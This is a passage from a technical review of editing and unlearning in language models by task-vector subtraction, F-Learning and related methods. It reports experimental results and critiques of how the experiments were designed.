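Zhou and colleagues studied this mixture in methods that make a model forget by retraining it instead of subtracting weights. They divided each answer into unwanted words, which contain the private or copyrighted information, and general words, such as articles and common phrases. On TOFU, a standard test of forgetting, suppressing whole answers with a method called NPO lowered the model's score for general usefulness from 0.76 to 0.11. Suppressing only the unwanted words still lowered the score by 74%, and the general words became less likely too, although the training no longer targeted them. The damage slowed when they also trained the model to keep producing the general words. Subtraction should have the same side effect wherever the gradients of the two sets of words overlap.

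In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained two LoRA updates for LLaMA-7B, an "expert" on ordinary instructions with good answers and an "anti-expert" on the same instructions with untruthful answers written by ChatGPT. Writing a convincing falsehood takes grammar and a coherent story, so subtracting the anti-expert from the expert also removes some of those skills. When the subtraction strength $\lambda$ was above 0.6, the text became noticeably repetitive, and at 1.0 it was completely corrupted. At 0.6, the model answered that a tortoise is faster than a hare in real life, then repeated sentences about the tortoise's shell. The best setting for plain subtraction was 0.2, which raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, only from 33.3% to 33.5%.

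A large $\lambda$ breaks a model because the damage to every overlapping skill grows in proportion to $\lambda$, and the effects that the small-step formula ignores grow even faster.

To keep the general skills, Hu and colleagues compare the two updates row by row. They take the direction midway between the expert's row $v^+$ and the anti-expert's row $v^-$, treat the anti-expert's component along it as general ability, and subtract only the remainder. Multiplying this out shows what the method amounts to:

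$$v' = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda\,\lVert v^-\rVert}{2\,\lVert v^+\rVert}\right)v^+ - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,v^-.$$

The new method subtracts half as much of the anti-expert as plain subtraction does at the same $\lambda$, and it also strengthens the expert. Comparing the two methods at equal $\lambda$ therefore favors the new one, but the smaller subtraction can't fully explain its advantage. At $\lambda = 2$, the new method removes as much of the anti-expert as plain subtraction does at $\lambda = 1$. Plain subtraction produces incoherent text at that point, while the model edited with the new method still writes normally and reaches its best TruthfulQA score, 36.0%. The strengthened expert seems to make up for the skills that subtraction removes.

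The starting point of the vector matters too. Hu and colleagues measured the anti-expert from plain LLaMA, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, so their vector included that whole skill. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, started from Alpaca-LoRA, a version of LLaMA that already followed instructions. They trained it further on toxic replies and subtracted only the change from this training, with a $\lambda$ of 0.4. The share of toxic replies to toxic instructions fell from 20% to 6%, while GPT-4's rating of the model's helpfulness on normal instructions fell slightly, from 7.87 to 7.63 out of 10. By the same reasoning, the three preliminary passes that made Ni and colleagues' vectors shorter should also have kept much of the question-and-answer format out of them.

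### Subtracting a LoRA update

LoRA stores its change to a weight matrix as a product of two matrices, $BA$. Reversing the sign of every number that LoRA trained therefore does nothing, since $(-B)(-A) = BA$. To negate the change, a developer must reverse the sign of only one matrix.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 Large. Originally, 5.8% of the model's sampled sentences were toxic. LoRA training on toxic internet comments raised this to 34.3%. Negating both factors left the rate at 34.3%, while negating only $B$ lowered it to 0.1%. Similarly, $\lambda$ should scale only one factor. With $\lambda$ at one half, scaling both would subtract a quarter of the update instead of half.

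Combining two LoRA updates can go wrong in a less obvious way. Zhang and colleagues' rule adds the factors separately, so subtracting a second update from a first gives

$$(B_1 - B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 - B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 - B_2A_1.$$

Only the first two terms belong to the intended difference. Hu and colleagues avoid the other two by computing each product before subtracting, but the result may no longer split into two small matrices, so it takes up more disk space.

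In the GPT-2 experiment, Zhang and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by no more than 0.5. This allowed a $\lambda$ of 1.0 for the LoRA update but only 0.5 for full fine-tuning, which left 2.0% of sentences toxic. They suggest that LoRA did better because it changes fewer numbers and so disturbs fewer unrelated abilities. Perplexity is a coarse check for fact editing, because a model can predict ordinary prose well and still have lost facts closely related to the one it was meant to forget.

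### Conditions under which negation provably works

In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove conditions under which subtraction removes one task and spares another. They study a single-layer transformer on yes-or-no classification tasks. Each input is a set of tokens. Some match the task's pattern, some match its opposite, and the rest are irrelevant. The correct label depends on whether the pattern or its opposite appears more often. The overlap $\alpha$ between two tasks' patterns ranges from −1 to 1. Tasks are unrelated when $\alpha = 0$, aligned when $\alpha$ is positive, and contradictory when it is negative, so learning one contradictory task makes the model worse at the other.

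The merged model contains the full task vector for the task to keep, minus $\lambda$ times the vector for the task to forget. For unrelated tasks, any $\lambda$ of zero or more gives a high loss on the task to forget, but $\lambda$ still can't be too large because the possible error on the task to keep grows in proportion to it. For contradictory tasks, $\lambda$ must lie between a small positive minimum and a maximum on the order of $1/\alpha^2$. For aligned tasks, the theorem gives no guarantee for subtraction. It covers only leaving out the vector for the task to forget or adding a small amount of it, and only when the alignment is well below 1.

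These guarantees are limited because the theorem doesn't cover removing an old fact that a model already holds. In the theorem, the merged model starts from weights that never trained on the task to forget, so a $\lambda$ of zero already counts as success for unrelated tasks.

Li and colleagues checked the pattern on images of handwritten digits, which a model had to classify as odd or even. They coloured the digits red or green in two datasets. In one, colour helped predict whether a digit was odd or even. In the other, colour had the same relationship to the correct answer, the opposite relationship or none.

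| Relation between the tasks | Best forgetting rate | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

For the aligned tasks, no tested rate removed one task without harming the other. The 5.0% accuracy for contradictory tasks is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was applying the opposite rule. "Keir Starmer" and "Andy Burnham" are contradictory answers to one question, but they are only loosely comparable to odd and even digits, because with only two labels, making one less likely makes the other more likely. A model that stops saying "Starmer" could give thousands of other names.

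A test on a language model comes closer to the case of old facts, because the model had already learned what it was supposed to forget. Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. They then subtracted a vector learned from the first Harry Potter book alone. The model's ability to reproduce that book, measured by how much of its output matched the original text in order, fell by 37%, compared with 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With a LoRA vector, the losses were 36%, 24% and 14%. The second Harry Potter book was also more closely aligned with the first, with a similarity of 0.50, than *Pride and Prejudice* was, at 0.24. This fits the prediction from gradient overlap and suggests that it would be hard to remove one fact about a person by subtraction alone without affecting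 closely related facts.

### Attempts to make the vector more precise

Most work on refining negation removes whole tasks from image classifiers. A collection of car photographs provides thousands of examples of the same skill, while a fact may be only a single name.

The results of negation depend heavily on how the developer fine-tuned the model. Kim and colleagues found that settings such as the learning rate changed the accuracy left on the unwanted task by up to 15 percentage points. Their method, NegMerge, fine-tunes 10 to 30 copies with different settings and compares the resulting task vectors weight by weight. It averages the changes to a weight if all the copies moved it in the same direction, and otherwise leaves the weight alone. In the three collections they examined, NegMerge changed only about 7% to 10% of the weights when it used 30 copies. Developers normally train many copies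 anyway to find good settings, so the method needn't add much computation.

On the smallest CLIP model, NegMerge lowered average accuracy on the eight unwanted collections to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (60.4% and 60.6%). Averaging all the vectors lowered accuracy on the unwanted collections to 22.5%, so about two-fifths of the gain came from averaging and the rest from requiring agreement. Kim and colleagues also tried the reverse on the car photographs, subtracting only the changes on which the copies disagreed. Accuracy was 40.2%, compared with 27.4% when they subtracted the agreed changes.

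Kim and colleagues also tried a task closer to forgetting individual items, in which a small classifier had to forget a random tenth of its training images. They compared the result with a classifier retrained from scratch without those images. Across four measures, including whether an attacker could tell which images the classifier had trained on, NegMerge differed from the retrained classifier by 1.07 points on average, and the best single vector differed by 1.62.

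Checking for agreement between copies filters out effects specific to one training run, but it can't separate a fact from its format, because every copy learns both. In a language model, the habit of replying with a bare name would probably pass this check as easily as the name itself.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, change the fine-tuning itself. Their analysis begins with the same small-step approximation. A task vector $\tau$ changes the model's output on an unrelated input $x$ by about $\tau \cdot J(x)$, where $J(x)$ is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, so interference disappears when the two are perpendicular. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to the loss for each layer's weight change $\Delta W$:

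$$\lVert \Delta W^{\top}\Delta W - I\rVert_F^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the columns of $\Delta W$ are perpendicular to one another and each has length 1. Liu and colleagues argue that vectors trained with this penalty also tend to be perpendicular to the vectors of other tasks, and their measurements on CLIP support this. They then compared how far negation could lower accuracy on the eight collections while the model kept at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy.

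| CLIP model and fine-tuning method | Unwanted tasks, without → with OrthoReg | ImageNet, without → with OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, all weights | 25.05% → 18.55% | 63.91% → 64.07% |
| Large model, all weights | 18.09% → 16.33% | 74.39% → 75.39% |
| Large model, attention only | 24.85% → 14.67% | 76.42% → 75.40% |
| Large model, linearised | 8.36% → 8.36% | 74.39% → 74.87% |

Attention-only training produced the largest gain but also lost one point on ImageNet, so some of the gain may reflect a stronger subtraction rather than a cleaner vector. The last row is the best evidence for the small-step account. Linearised fine-tuning replaces the model with its first-order approximation, so that outputs change in exact proportion to changes in the weights. Negation removed far more of the unwanted tasks after linearised fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. However, linearised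 training can double memory use and take two to three times as long.

OrthoReg's requirement that each column have length 1 could be a problem for single facts. When the model already knows a fact, the fact's vector is short, and the penalty would add length that has little to do with the fact. Perpendicular vectors could also stop the forgetting from spreading to rewordings of a question, which a developer wants it to reach.

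## Does forgetting the old fact first help the model learn the new one?

F-Learning subtracts a task vector for the old facts and then fine-tunes the model on the new ones. Ni and colleagues explain the idea by comparing models with people. They argue that someone who grew up believing the Earth is flat will struggle to accept that it is round, and would learn this more easily after forgetting the old belief. The gradient account gives less reason to expect an old fact to interfere with learning, because ordinary fine-tuning already pushes down an old answer most strongly when the model is confident in it.

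### The procedure, followed through five questions

Let $FT\{\theta, K\}$ be the weights that result from fine-tuning a model with weights $\theta$ on a set of facts $K$. F-Learning has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the old facts, which gives $FT\{\theta, K_{old}\}$.
2. Take the difference from the starting weights, $\tau_{old} = FT\{\theta, K_{old}\} - \theta$.
3. Subtract a multiple of it from the starting weights, $\theta' = \theta - \lambda\tau_{old}$.
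4. Fine-tune the result on the new facts, which gives the updated model $\theta^* = FT\{\theta', K_{new}\}$.

Both training sets use the same questions and format but different answers. Ni and colleagues warn that the subtraction makes sense only if the model has already learned the old facts. Otherwise there is nothing to forget, and the subtraction may damage other knowledge.

They print LLaMA2-7B's answers to five zsRE questions at each stage, with $\lambda$ set to 0.3. One of the questions is the reworded one about Watts Humphrey, "What university did Watts Humphrey take part in?"

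| Question about | Old answer | After subtraction | After fine-tuning | Intended new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Humphrey's university | Trinity College | The Wire | University of Michigan | University of Michigan |
| The artist behind *Call the Doctor* | Riders in the Sky | Doctor Who | The X-Files | The X-Files |
| Denny Herzig's role in football | midfielder | midfielder | goalkeeper | winger |
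| The family of Ramalinaceae | Ramales | Ramales | Lamiinae | Lamiinae |
| The architect of Toodyay Fire Station | Wong Tung and Partners | Wong Tung | Wyndham Lewis | Wyndham Lewis |

For Humphrey, the subtraction removed more than the name of one college, because the model then answered with *The Wire*, a television series. Fine-tuning still taught it the intended answer. For Denny Herzig, the subtraction left the answer as "midfielder", and fine-tuning then changed it to "goalkeeper" instead of the intended "winger". The subtraction also left "Ramales" unchanged, but the model then learned "Lamiinae". Five hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern, but the last one shows that a model can learn a new answer even when the forgetting step hasn't changed the old one.

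### What the experiments found

Ni and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-7B, and added GPT-2 XL in their 2024 conference version. They used 19,085 items from zsRE and 10,000 from CounterFact, but tested BLOOM-7B only on zsRE. Before any update, they trained each model for three passes on the old facts. For full fine-tuning, they then trained this starting model on the new facts. For F-Learning, they trained the starting model for three more passes on the old facts, subtracted the resulting change in weights from it, and then trained it for three passes on the new facts.

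The results for LLaMA2-7B were as follows, in per cent.

| Method | zsRE reliability | zsRE generality | zsRE locality | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generality | CounterFact locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.70 | 43.17 | – | 18.47 | 16.95 | – |
| LoRA | 43.10 | 42.20 | 70.83 | 30.56 | 23.24 | 40.08 |
| F-Learning, LoRA in both stages | 46.91 | 46.21 | 72.50 | 31.17 | 23.63 | 40.42 |
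| Full fine-tuning | 81.02 | 74.67 | 70.51 | 65.99 | 44.08 | 28.34 |
| F-Learning, full fine-tuning in both stages | 84.65 | 81.51 | 70.92 | 69.53 | 45.56 | 28.41 |
| F-Learning, LoRA forgets and full fine-tuning learns | 82.43 | 77.38 | 71.04 | 78.73 | 51.67 | 29.49 |
| MEMIT | 83.57 | 79.06 | 70.52 | 61.94 | 37.45 | 21.90 |

Forgetting first raised reliability by 3.6 points on zsRE and 3.5 on CounterFact when both stages used full fine-tuning. On zsRE, generality rose by almost twice as much as reliability. This could be because subtraction weakens the old answer under wordings that ordinary training barely affects, but the pattern was reversed on CounterFact.

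On the other models, the gains ranged from almost nothing to 24 points. Each cell gives the score for full fine-tuning, then for F-Learning with full fine-tuning in both stages.

| Model and dataset | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, zsRE | 70.52 → 83.06 | 66.69 → 79.50 | 65.26 → 70.09 |
| LLaMA-7B, CounterFact | 32.13 → 56.39 | 31.95 → 39.75 | 32.51 → 31.87 |
| BLOOM-7B, zsRE | 44.60 → 44.79 | 43.52 → 43.83 | 63.74 → 69.26 |
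| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 45.96 → 46.92 | 44.73 → 44.96 | 74.95 → 76.86 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 21.05 → 21.32 | 15.95 → 16.41 | 33.67 → 34.39 |

BLOOM-7B learned hardly any more of the new answers with F-Learning, but it kept 5.5 points more of its answers to unrelated questions. Ni and colleagues take this as evidence that forgetting the old facts first lets a model learn new ones with less disturbance to its other knowledge.

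ROME is a weak baseline in these tests. It left LLaMA2-7B's reliability on zsRE almost unchanged, at 43.67%, and locality at 93.14%, so its edits seem to have had very little effect. Ni and colleagues suggest that ROME changes too few weights to override the many old facts in the model.

### Forgetting with LoRA and learning with full fine-tuning

Subtracting a vector produced by full fine-tuning sometimes destroyed the model's basic functions, so Ni and colleagues tried using LoRA to produce the vector and full fine-tuning to teach the new facts. Their LoRA training changed only the query and value matrices in attention, which help determine where each token gets information and what information it gets. The LoRA vector is much shorter, so they could scale it by a $\lambda$ of 2 or 3, compared with 0.3 or less for a full fine-tuning vector.

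This combination gave the best result on CounterFact with LLaMA2-7B, 78.73%, but it was not consistently the best. On CounterFact with LLaMA-7B it reached 32.43%, about the same as full fine-tuning alone, while generality fell from 31.95% to 26.89%. With GPT-2 XL, reliability on CounterFact was 19.8%, slightly below full fine-tuning.

Ni and colleagues accept that models keep most facts in their feed-forward layers, which this subtraction doesn't change. They propose that it instead disturbs patterns and relationships in attention associated with the old facts, and that this makes the new facts easier to learn. To support this, they measured how far the weights moved in layers 6, 15, 24 and 30. Full fine-tuning vectors changed the feed-forward parts more than attention, while LoRA vectors made small changes to attention only. But LoRA was set up to change only attention, so these distances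 can't show that attention held anything about the old facts.

The proposal also fits badly with the idea that forgetting the old fact makes room for the new one. If the old fact is still in the feed-forward layers after the subtraction, but the model learns the new one more easily, the benefit comes from something other than removing the old fact.

### Training time and other abilities

F-Learning takes about twice as long as full fine-tuning because it trains twice. For 100 zsRE edits to LLaMA2-7B, Ni and colleagues report 52.2 seconds, compared with 25.4 for full fine-tuning and 862 for MEMIT. They add that a developer can reuse the forgetting vector. This saves time when the developer tries several values of $\lambda$ or repeats the second stage, but updating different facts requires a new vector.

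They also tested LLaMA2-7B on mathematics and general knowledge, with $\lambda$ at 0.3. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, was 2.35% for the starting model, 2.5% after forgetting and 1.44% after learning the new facts. On MATH, a harder set, the corresponding figures were 3.2%, 3% and 1.96%. Average accuracy over twelve sets of MMLU questions rose from 24.98% to 25.89% and then 28.93%, but results varied widely by subject. College chemistry rose from 24% to 41%, while college mathematics fell from 29% to 26%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stayed at about 60% after forgetting and dropped to 55.39% after learning the new facts.

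Ni and colleagues conclude that their method has very little effect on other abilities. But their tests could hardly have detected harm, at least in maths and on MMLU, because the starting model had no ability to lose on those tasks. MMLU questions offer four choices, so guessing scores 25%, and the starting model was already at that level. They also don't report the same scores for full fine-tuning, so readers can't separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of training on thousands of false facts. On HellaSwag, where the starting model did have some ability, the harm came with the learning stage.

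The rise in chemistry is harder to explain. Ni and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained relevant knowledge, but false answers to questions like Humphrey's seem unlikely to teach chemistry. The scores are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 questions in that subject, so each score has a standard error of four or five points. Chemistry also showed the largest change of the twelve subjects. The rows for college medicine and mathematics contain identical figures, probably because of a copying error.

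### Other explanations for the gain

The earlier example with three names shows how large a head start forgetting could give. There, subtraction lowered Starmer's probability from 0.90 to 0.62 and raised Burnham's from 0.02 to 0.05. Training on "Andy Burnham" from each starting point, with the same steps as before, gives these probabilities for the new answer:

| Training steps on the new answer | Without forgetting | After forgetting |
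|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The lead from forgetting first peaks at about seven percentage points and is almost gone after five steps. The calculation covers only the wording used in training, but it suggests that forgetting first will look best when training stops early.

Training probably did stop early in these experiments. Full fine-tuning reached only 81% on zsRE and 66% on CounterFact with LLaMA2-7B, whereas the breadth-first fine-tuning of Yang and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B at least 97% of each group of facts in five passes, though with only 1,000 facts. F-Learning helped most on CounterFact with LLaMA-7B, where full fine-tuning reached only 32%, less than half its score with LLaMA2-7B. In that experiment, Ni and colleagues used one fifth of the learning rate they used for LLaMA2-7B, so the baseline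 may have had more left to learn. GPT-2 XL doesn't fit this pattern. Full fine-tuning at the same low learning rate scored only 21% on CounterFact, yet forgetting first added just 0.3 points.

The baseline may have stopped too early, so the lack of a control with equal training matters. After the starting point, F-Learning made six passes through the questions and full fine-tuning made three. The extra passes used the old answers, and the method then subtracted their effect, so they didn't give the model more practice on the new ones. But a developer with time for six passes could use them all on the new facts, and Ni and colleagues don't report how well that works. They also don't report subtracting a random vector of the same length, or one learned from unrelated facts. Either control would help show whether the gain depends on forgetting these particular facts.

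#### Planted facts

The three preliminary passes on the old facts favour the method partly because they strengthen the old answers, which increases the head start that forgetting could give. If the model began by giving Starmer a probability of 0.998 and the other two names 0.001 each, training would take two steps just to raise Burnham's probability to 0.05.

The planted old answers also make the experiment less like a real update. The model has just learned them from three passes over a set of short questions, and the forgetting vector comes from three more passes over the same set, so subtracting it may partly reverse the recent training. The model learned the facts in its original training differently, from many documents that worded them in many ways. The results are therefore more direct evidence that forgetting helps replace recently fine-tuned answers than that it helps replace facts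 the model learned originally. Planting is still useful, because without it many of zsRE's "old facts" would be answers the model had never learned.

#### The choice of forgetting rate

The values of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.05 to 3 depending on the model, dataset and type of training. Most of this range is due to the difference in length between LoRA and full fine-tuning vectors. When both stages used full fine-tuning, $\lambda$ ranged only from 0.05 to 0.3.

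A more serious problem is that Ni and colleagues list the values of $\lambda$ they used but describe no separate set of facts for choosing them. F-Learning with $\lambda = 0$ is plain fine-tuning, so a search that includes values close to zero should do about as well as the baseline or better on the data used to choose $\lambda$, even if forgetting is useless. If they chose $\lambda$ by the final scores, part of the gain comes from trying several values.

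The 24-point gain with LLaMA-7B also came with the smallest $\lambda$, 0.05. It seems odd that subtracting a twentieth of a vector, from training at a low learning rate, should help more than any other subtraction in the paper. On the same task, subtracting three times a LoRA vector gained 0.3 points. With LLaMA2-7B the order was reversed: LoRA forgetting gained far more than full forgetting. The interference explanation does not predict this reversal.

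#### Starting scores and missing repeats

LLaMA2-7B's starting score of 43.70% on zsRE probably came from partial credit. That credit helped both methods, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them, but it does mean their final scores should be compared with the starting score. Full fine-tuning gained 37.3 points and F-Learning gained 41.0, so forgetting contributed about a tenth of F-Learning's improvement. With LoRA, plain training finished slightly below the starting score and F-Learning finished 3.2 points above it, so neither LoRA version seems to have taught the model many of the new facts.

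Ni and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars. With 19,085 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of up to about 0.4 points. BLOOM-7B's gain of 0.19 is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and so is GPT-2 XL's gain of 0.27 on CounterFact. The gains of 3.5 points or more are too large to come from the choice of questions, but they could come from differences between training runs, such as the order of the examples.

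The consistency of the results is some evidence for the method. With full fine-tuning in both stages, reliability and generality rose in all seven combinations of model and dataset, and locality rose in six. If reliability were equally likely to rise or fall in each combination, it would rise in all seven about once in 128 attempts. But the seven aren't fully independent, and tuning $\lambda$ makes a run of small gains more likely, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive.

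### Tests by other researchers

In *CoME*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) compared F-Learning with full fine-tuning on 10,000 facts from each dataset. They started from the unedited GPT-J and LLaMA-3-8B and list those models' scores too. Their 95% confidence intervals are mostly ±0.5 points or less. The last column gives the reliability of PMET, a method related to MEMIT that also uses attention when calculating its edit.

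| Model and dataset | Reliability, full fine-tuning → F-Learning | Generality, full fine-tuning → F-Learning | Locality, full fine-tuning → F-Learning | PMET reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 29.0% → 30.5% | 28.1% → 30.8% | 71.4% → 73.7% | 99.5% |
| LLaMA-3, CounterFact | 20.0% → 25.0% | 23.4% → 23.9% | 78.9% → 84.8% | 90.5% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 52.2% → 58.8% | 49.6% → 55.4% | 24.5% → 24.8% | 86.5% |
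| LLaMA-3, zsRE | 61.5% → 64.1% | 60.1% → 61.5% | 44.2% → 45.0% | 90.2% |

F-Learning again did better in every comparison, and the intervals for reliability never overlapped. This is good evidence that the direction of the original result holds outside the laboratory that first reported it. However, the intervals probably reflect variation between test facts, not between training runs.

Both methods had learned very little. Fewer than a third of the edits succeeded after F-Learning, even under CounterFact's lenient scoring. The same comparison includes FT-W, a kind of fine-tuning that uses weight decay. It reached 99.4% on CounterFact with GPT-J, but its locality was much lower (46.9%) and it produced repetitive text. So F-Learning slightly improved a poor fine-tuning run, and the result doesn't show what forgetting would add to a good one.

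*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, from February 2026, tests F-Learning in a setting where training succeeded. Using LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, every method reached a reliability of 97% to 98%, so forgetting could add almost nothing for the trained wordings. The comparison is therefore on rewordings and on MMLU, where the two models originally scored 70.28% and 71.74%. MQuAKE is a dataset of linked facts.

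| Model and dataset | Generality, LoRA → F-Learning | MMLU, LoRA → F-Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, CounterFact | 49.25% → 51.85% | 69.31% → 66.85% |
| Llama, zsRE | 70.40% → 71.30% | 70.02% → 67.32% |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 90.97% → 95.20% | 69.89% → 65.04% |
| Qwen, CounterFact | 25.29% → 28.71% | 70.47% → 58.29% |
| Qwen, zsRE | 68.95% → 70.00% | 71.46% → 60.17% |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 47.47% → 58.70% | 71.51% → 59.42% |

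Generality rose in all six cases, by 1 to 11 points, as one would expect if the subtraction also affects wordings outside the training set. On reworded prompts, Qwen gave the outdated answer 7.07% of the time on CounterFact, compared with 9.81% after LoRA alone, and 1.20% of the time on MQuAKE, compared with 3.57%.

The loss of general knowledge is much larger than Ni and colleagues' tests suggested. Plain LoRA left Qwen's MMLU score almost unchanged, but F-Learning lowered it by 11 to 12 points. On CounterFact, F-Learning improved generality by 3.4 points. Unlike the planted LLaMA2-7B, these models started far above chance, so their scores had room to fall. Part of the damage could come from the settings, since $\lambda$ strongly affects how much knowledge a subtraction destroys. These researchers were testing F-Learning as a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it carefully.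 A developer who tuned $\lambda$ to protect MMLU might lose less general knowledge, perhaps by giving up some of the gain in generality.

The same experiments included facts that change several times, such as the succession of chief executives at Amazon. F-Learning preserved earlier updates better than LoRA did. Llama lost 46.13 points on previously stored facts with F-Learning and 55.28 with LoRA, while Qwen lost 37.32 and 53.39. But F-Learning's accuracy on the latest updates was lower, by 2 points with Llama and 4 with Qwen. F-Learning showed no clear advantage when the update was a change to a programming interface. Qwen's first attempt at a program passed the tests 17.26% of the time after F-Learning and 17.68% after LoRA, although F-Learning did slightly better when the model had five attempts.

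### Removing the old fact while adding the new one

F-Learning treats every part of the old vector as something to remove. Feng, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *GeoEdit*, object that this assumes a conflict everywhere and places no limit on the damage from forgetting. Their method fine-tunes the same starting model separately on the old and the new facts, which gives two task vectors. It divides each into pieces, one for each neuron, and compresses the pieces from 4,096 numbers to 512 with a small neural network. It then looks at the angle $\phi$ between the compressed old piece $h_{old}$ and new piece $h_{new}$:

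$$h_{edit} = \begin{cases} \alpha h_{old} + \beta h_{new} & \text{if } \phi < 85^\circ,\\ 0 & \text{if } 85^\circ \le \phi \le 95^\circ,\\ -\alpha h_{old} + \beta h_{new} & \text{if } \phi > 95^\circ.\end{cases}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on how important each neuron was during training. When the two pieces are nearly perpendicular, GeoEdit leaves the neuron unchanged, on the assumption that updating it would mainly disturb general knowledge. It subtracts the old piece only when the two point in opposing directions.

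With full fine-tuning of LLaMA2-7B on zsRE, GeoEdit scored 85.21% for reliability, 82.43% for generality and 75.71% for locality. When Feng and colleagues replaced the subtraction for conflicting neurons with plain fine-tuning, reliability fell to 82.57% and generality to 79.40%. Subtraction therefore seems to add about three points to each, even though it applies to only some of the neurons. Without the rule that leaves nearly perpendicular neurons unchanged, locality fell to 71.70%, so the gain in locality came mostly from that rule.

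These results give F-Learning less independent support than they appear to. Feng and colleagues use the same setup with planted facts, and their scores for F-Learning and the baselines match Ni and colleagues' to two decimal places, so they didn't rerun the original comparison. They also call their rule for conflicting neurons "forget-then-learn", but the formula adds the new update and subtracts the old one in a single operation, and training on the new facts starts from the original model. If this works as well as F-Learning, the model doesn't have to forget the old facts before it is trained on the new ones. GeoEdit is also faster than F-Learning, because its two training runs can take place at the same time. For 1,000 zsRE edits, GeoEdit took 1,028 seconds, F-Learning 1,670 and full fine-tuning 810.

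Before compression, most angles between old and new pieces were close to 90 degrees. Unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular, which hides any weak conflict. After compression, the angles ranged from 0 to 180 degrees. Feng and colleagues read this spread as revealing real conflicts, but unrelated vectors in 512 dimensions would still mostly lie within about five degrees of perpendicular. The spread must therefore come largely from how the compressing network arranges its outputs, so it is unclear how well the compressed angles measure conflict between facts.

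Jung and colleagues also remove the old fact, but they do so during the edit because they worry that a gap between forgetting and learning can distort other knowledge. Methods such as MEMIT and PMET begin by finding a change $\delta$ to an internal vector that makes the model give the new answer. Their method, CoME, finds a second change, $\delta'$, that makes the model give the old answer. It estimates what the two changes have in common, which should include the ability to write a fluent reply, and subtracts only the rest of $\delta'$. It also limits the subtraction to the 20% of components where the subtracted amount is largest, because unrestricted forgetting harmed locality. On CounterFact with LLaMA-3, adding CoME to PMET raised reliability from 90.5% to 92.4% and generality from 79.2% to 83.6%, while locality fell from 75.3% to 73.3%. The gains resemble those of F-Learning, but PMET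 already worked without CoME.

CoRSA, the method from the 2026 experiments with Llama and Qwen, does not use subtraction. It trains on the new answers and adds DPO, which can keep making the new answer more likely relative to the old one after cross-entropy has little effect. It also computes each training step at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which favours weights that can change slightly in any direction without much harm. On CounterFact with Qwen, CoRSA reached a generality of 39.71%, compared with F-Learning's 28.71%, and kept MMLU at 70.81%. It gave the outdated answer to only 1.28% of reworded prompts. Gangadhar and Stratos found that DPO slightly lowered their editing score, so much of CoRSA's advantage may come from the search for stable weights.

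Other papers keep the separate erasing step but limit it to specific parts of the model. *ForGet* (2025) locates the old fact within the model and erases it there before inserting the new one. In *KELE*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) erase what remains of the old fact in chosen layers and report that edited versions of GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B become substantially better at questions that combine several facts.

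All these methods need the old answer as well as the new one, but a developer may have only a list of corrections. Feng and colleagues suggest first asking the model each question and treating its reply as the old fact. This adds computation for every edit, and an open-ended question may have no single reply to subtract.

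## Can an update be averaged into a model or moved from one model to another?

A developer who has fine-tuned a model on new facts doesn't have to keep the whole change. If fine-tuning moved the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_{\text{new}}$, averaging keeps only a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference:

$$\theta + \alpha(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

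This adds $\alpha$ times the task vector for the new facts, just as negation subtracts $\lambda$ times the vector for the old ones.

A small example shows what averaging can and can't do. Suppose each question has only two possible answers, so that their probabilities depend on how far one score leads the other, and that changes in the scores are proportional to changes in the weights. Fine-tuning raises Burnham's lead over Starmer from −4 to +4 on the trained question, but only to +1 on a reworded version. It also affects a question about the prime minister of Australia, where the correct answer's lead over Burnham falls from +4 to −1.

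| Fraction kept ($\alpha$) | New answer, trained question | New answer, rewording | Correct answer, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 6% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 44% | 56% |
| 1 | 98% | 73% | 27% |

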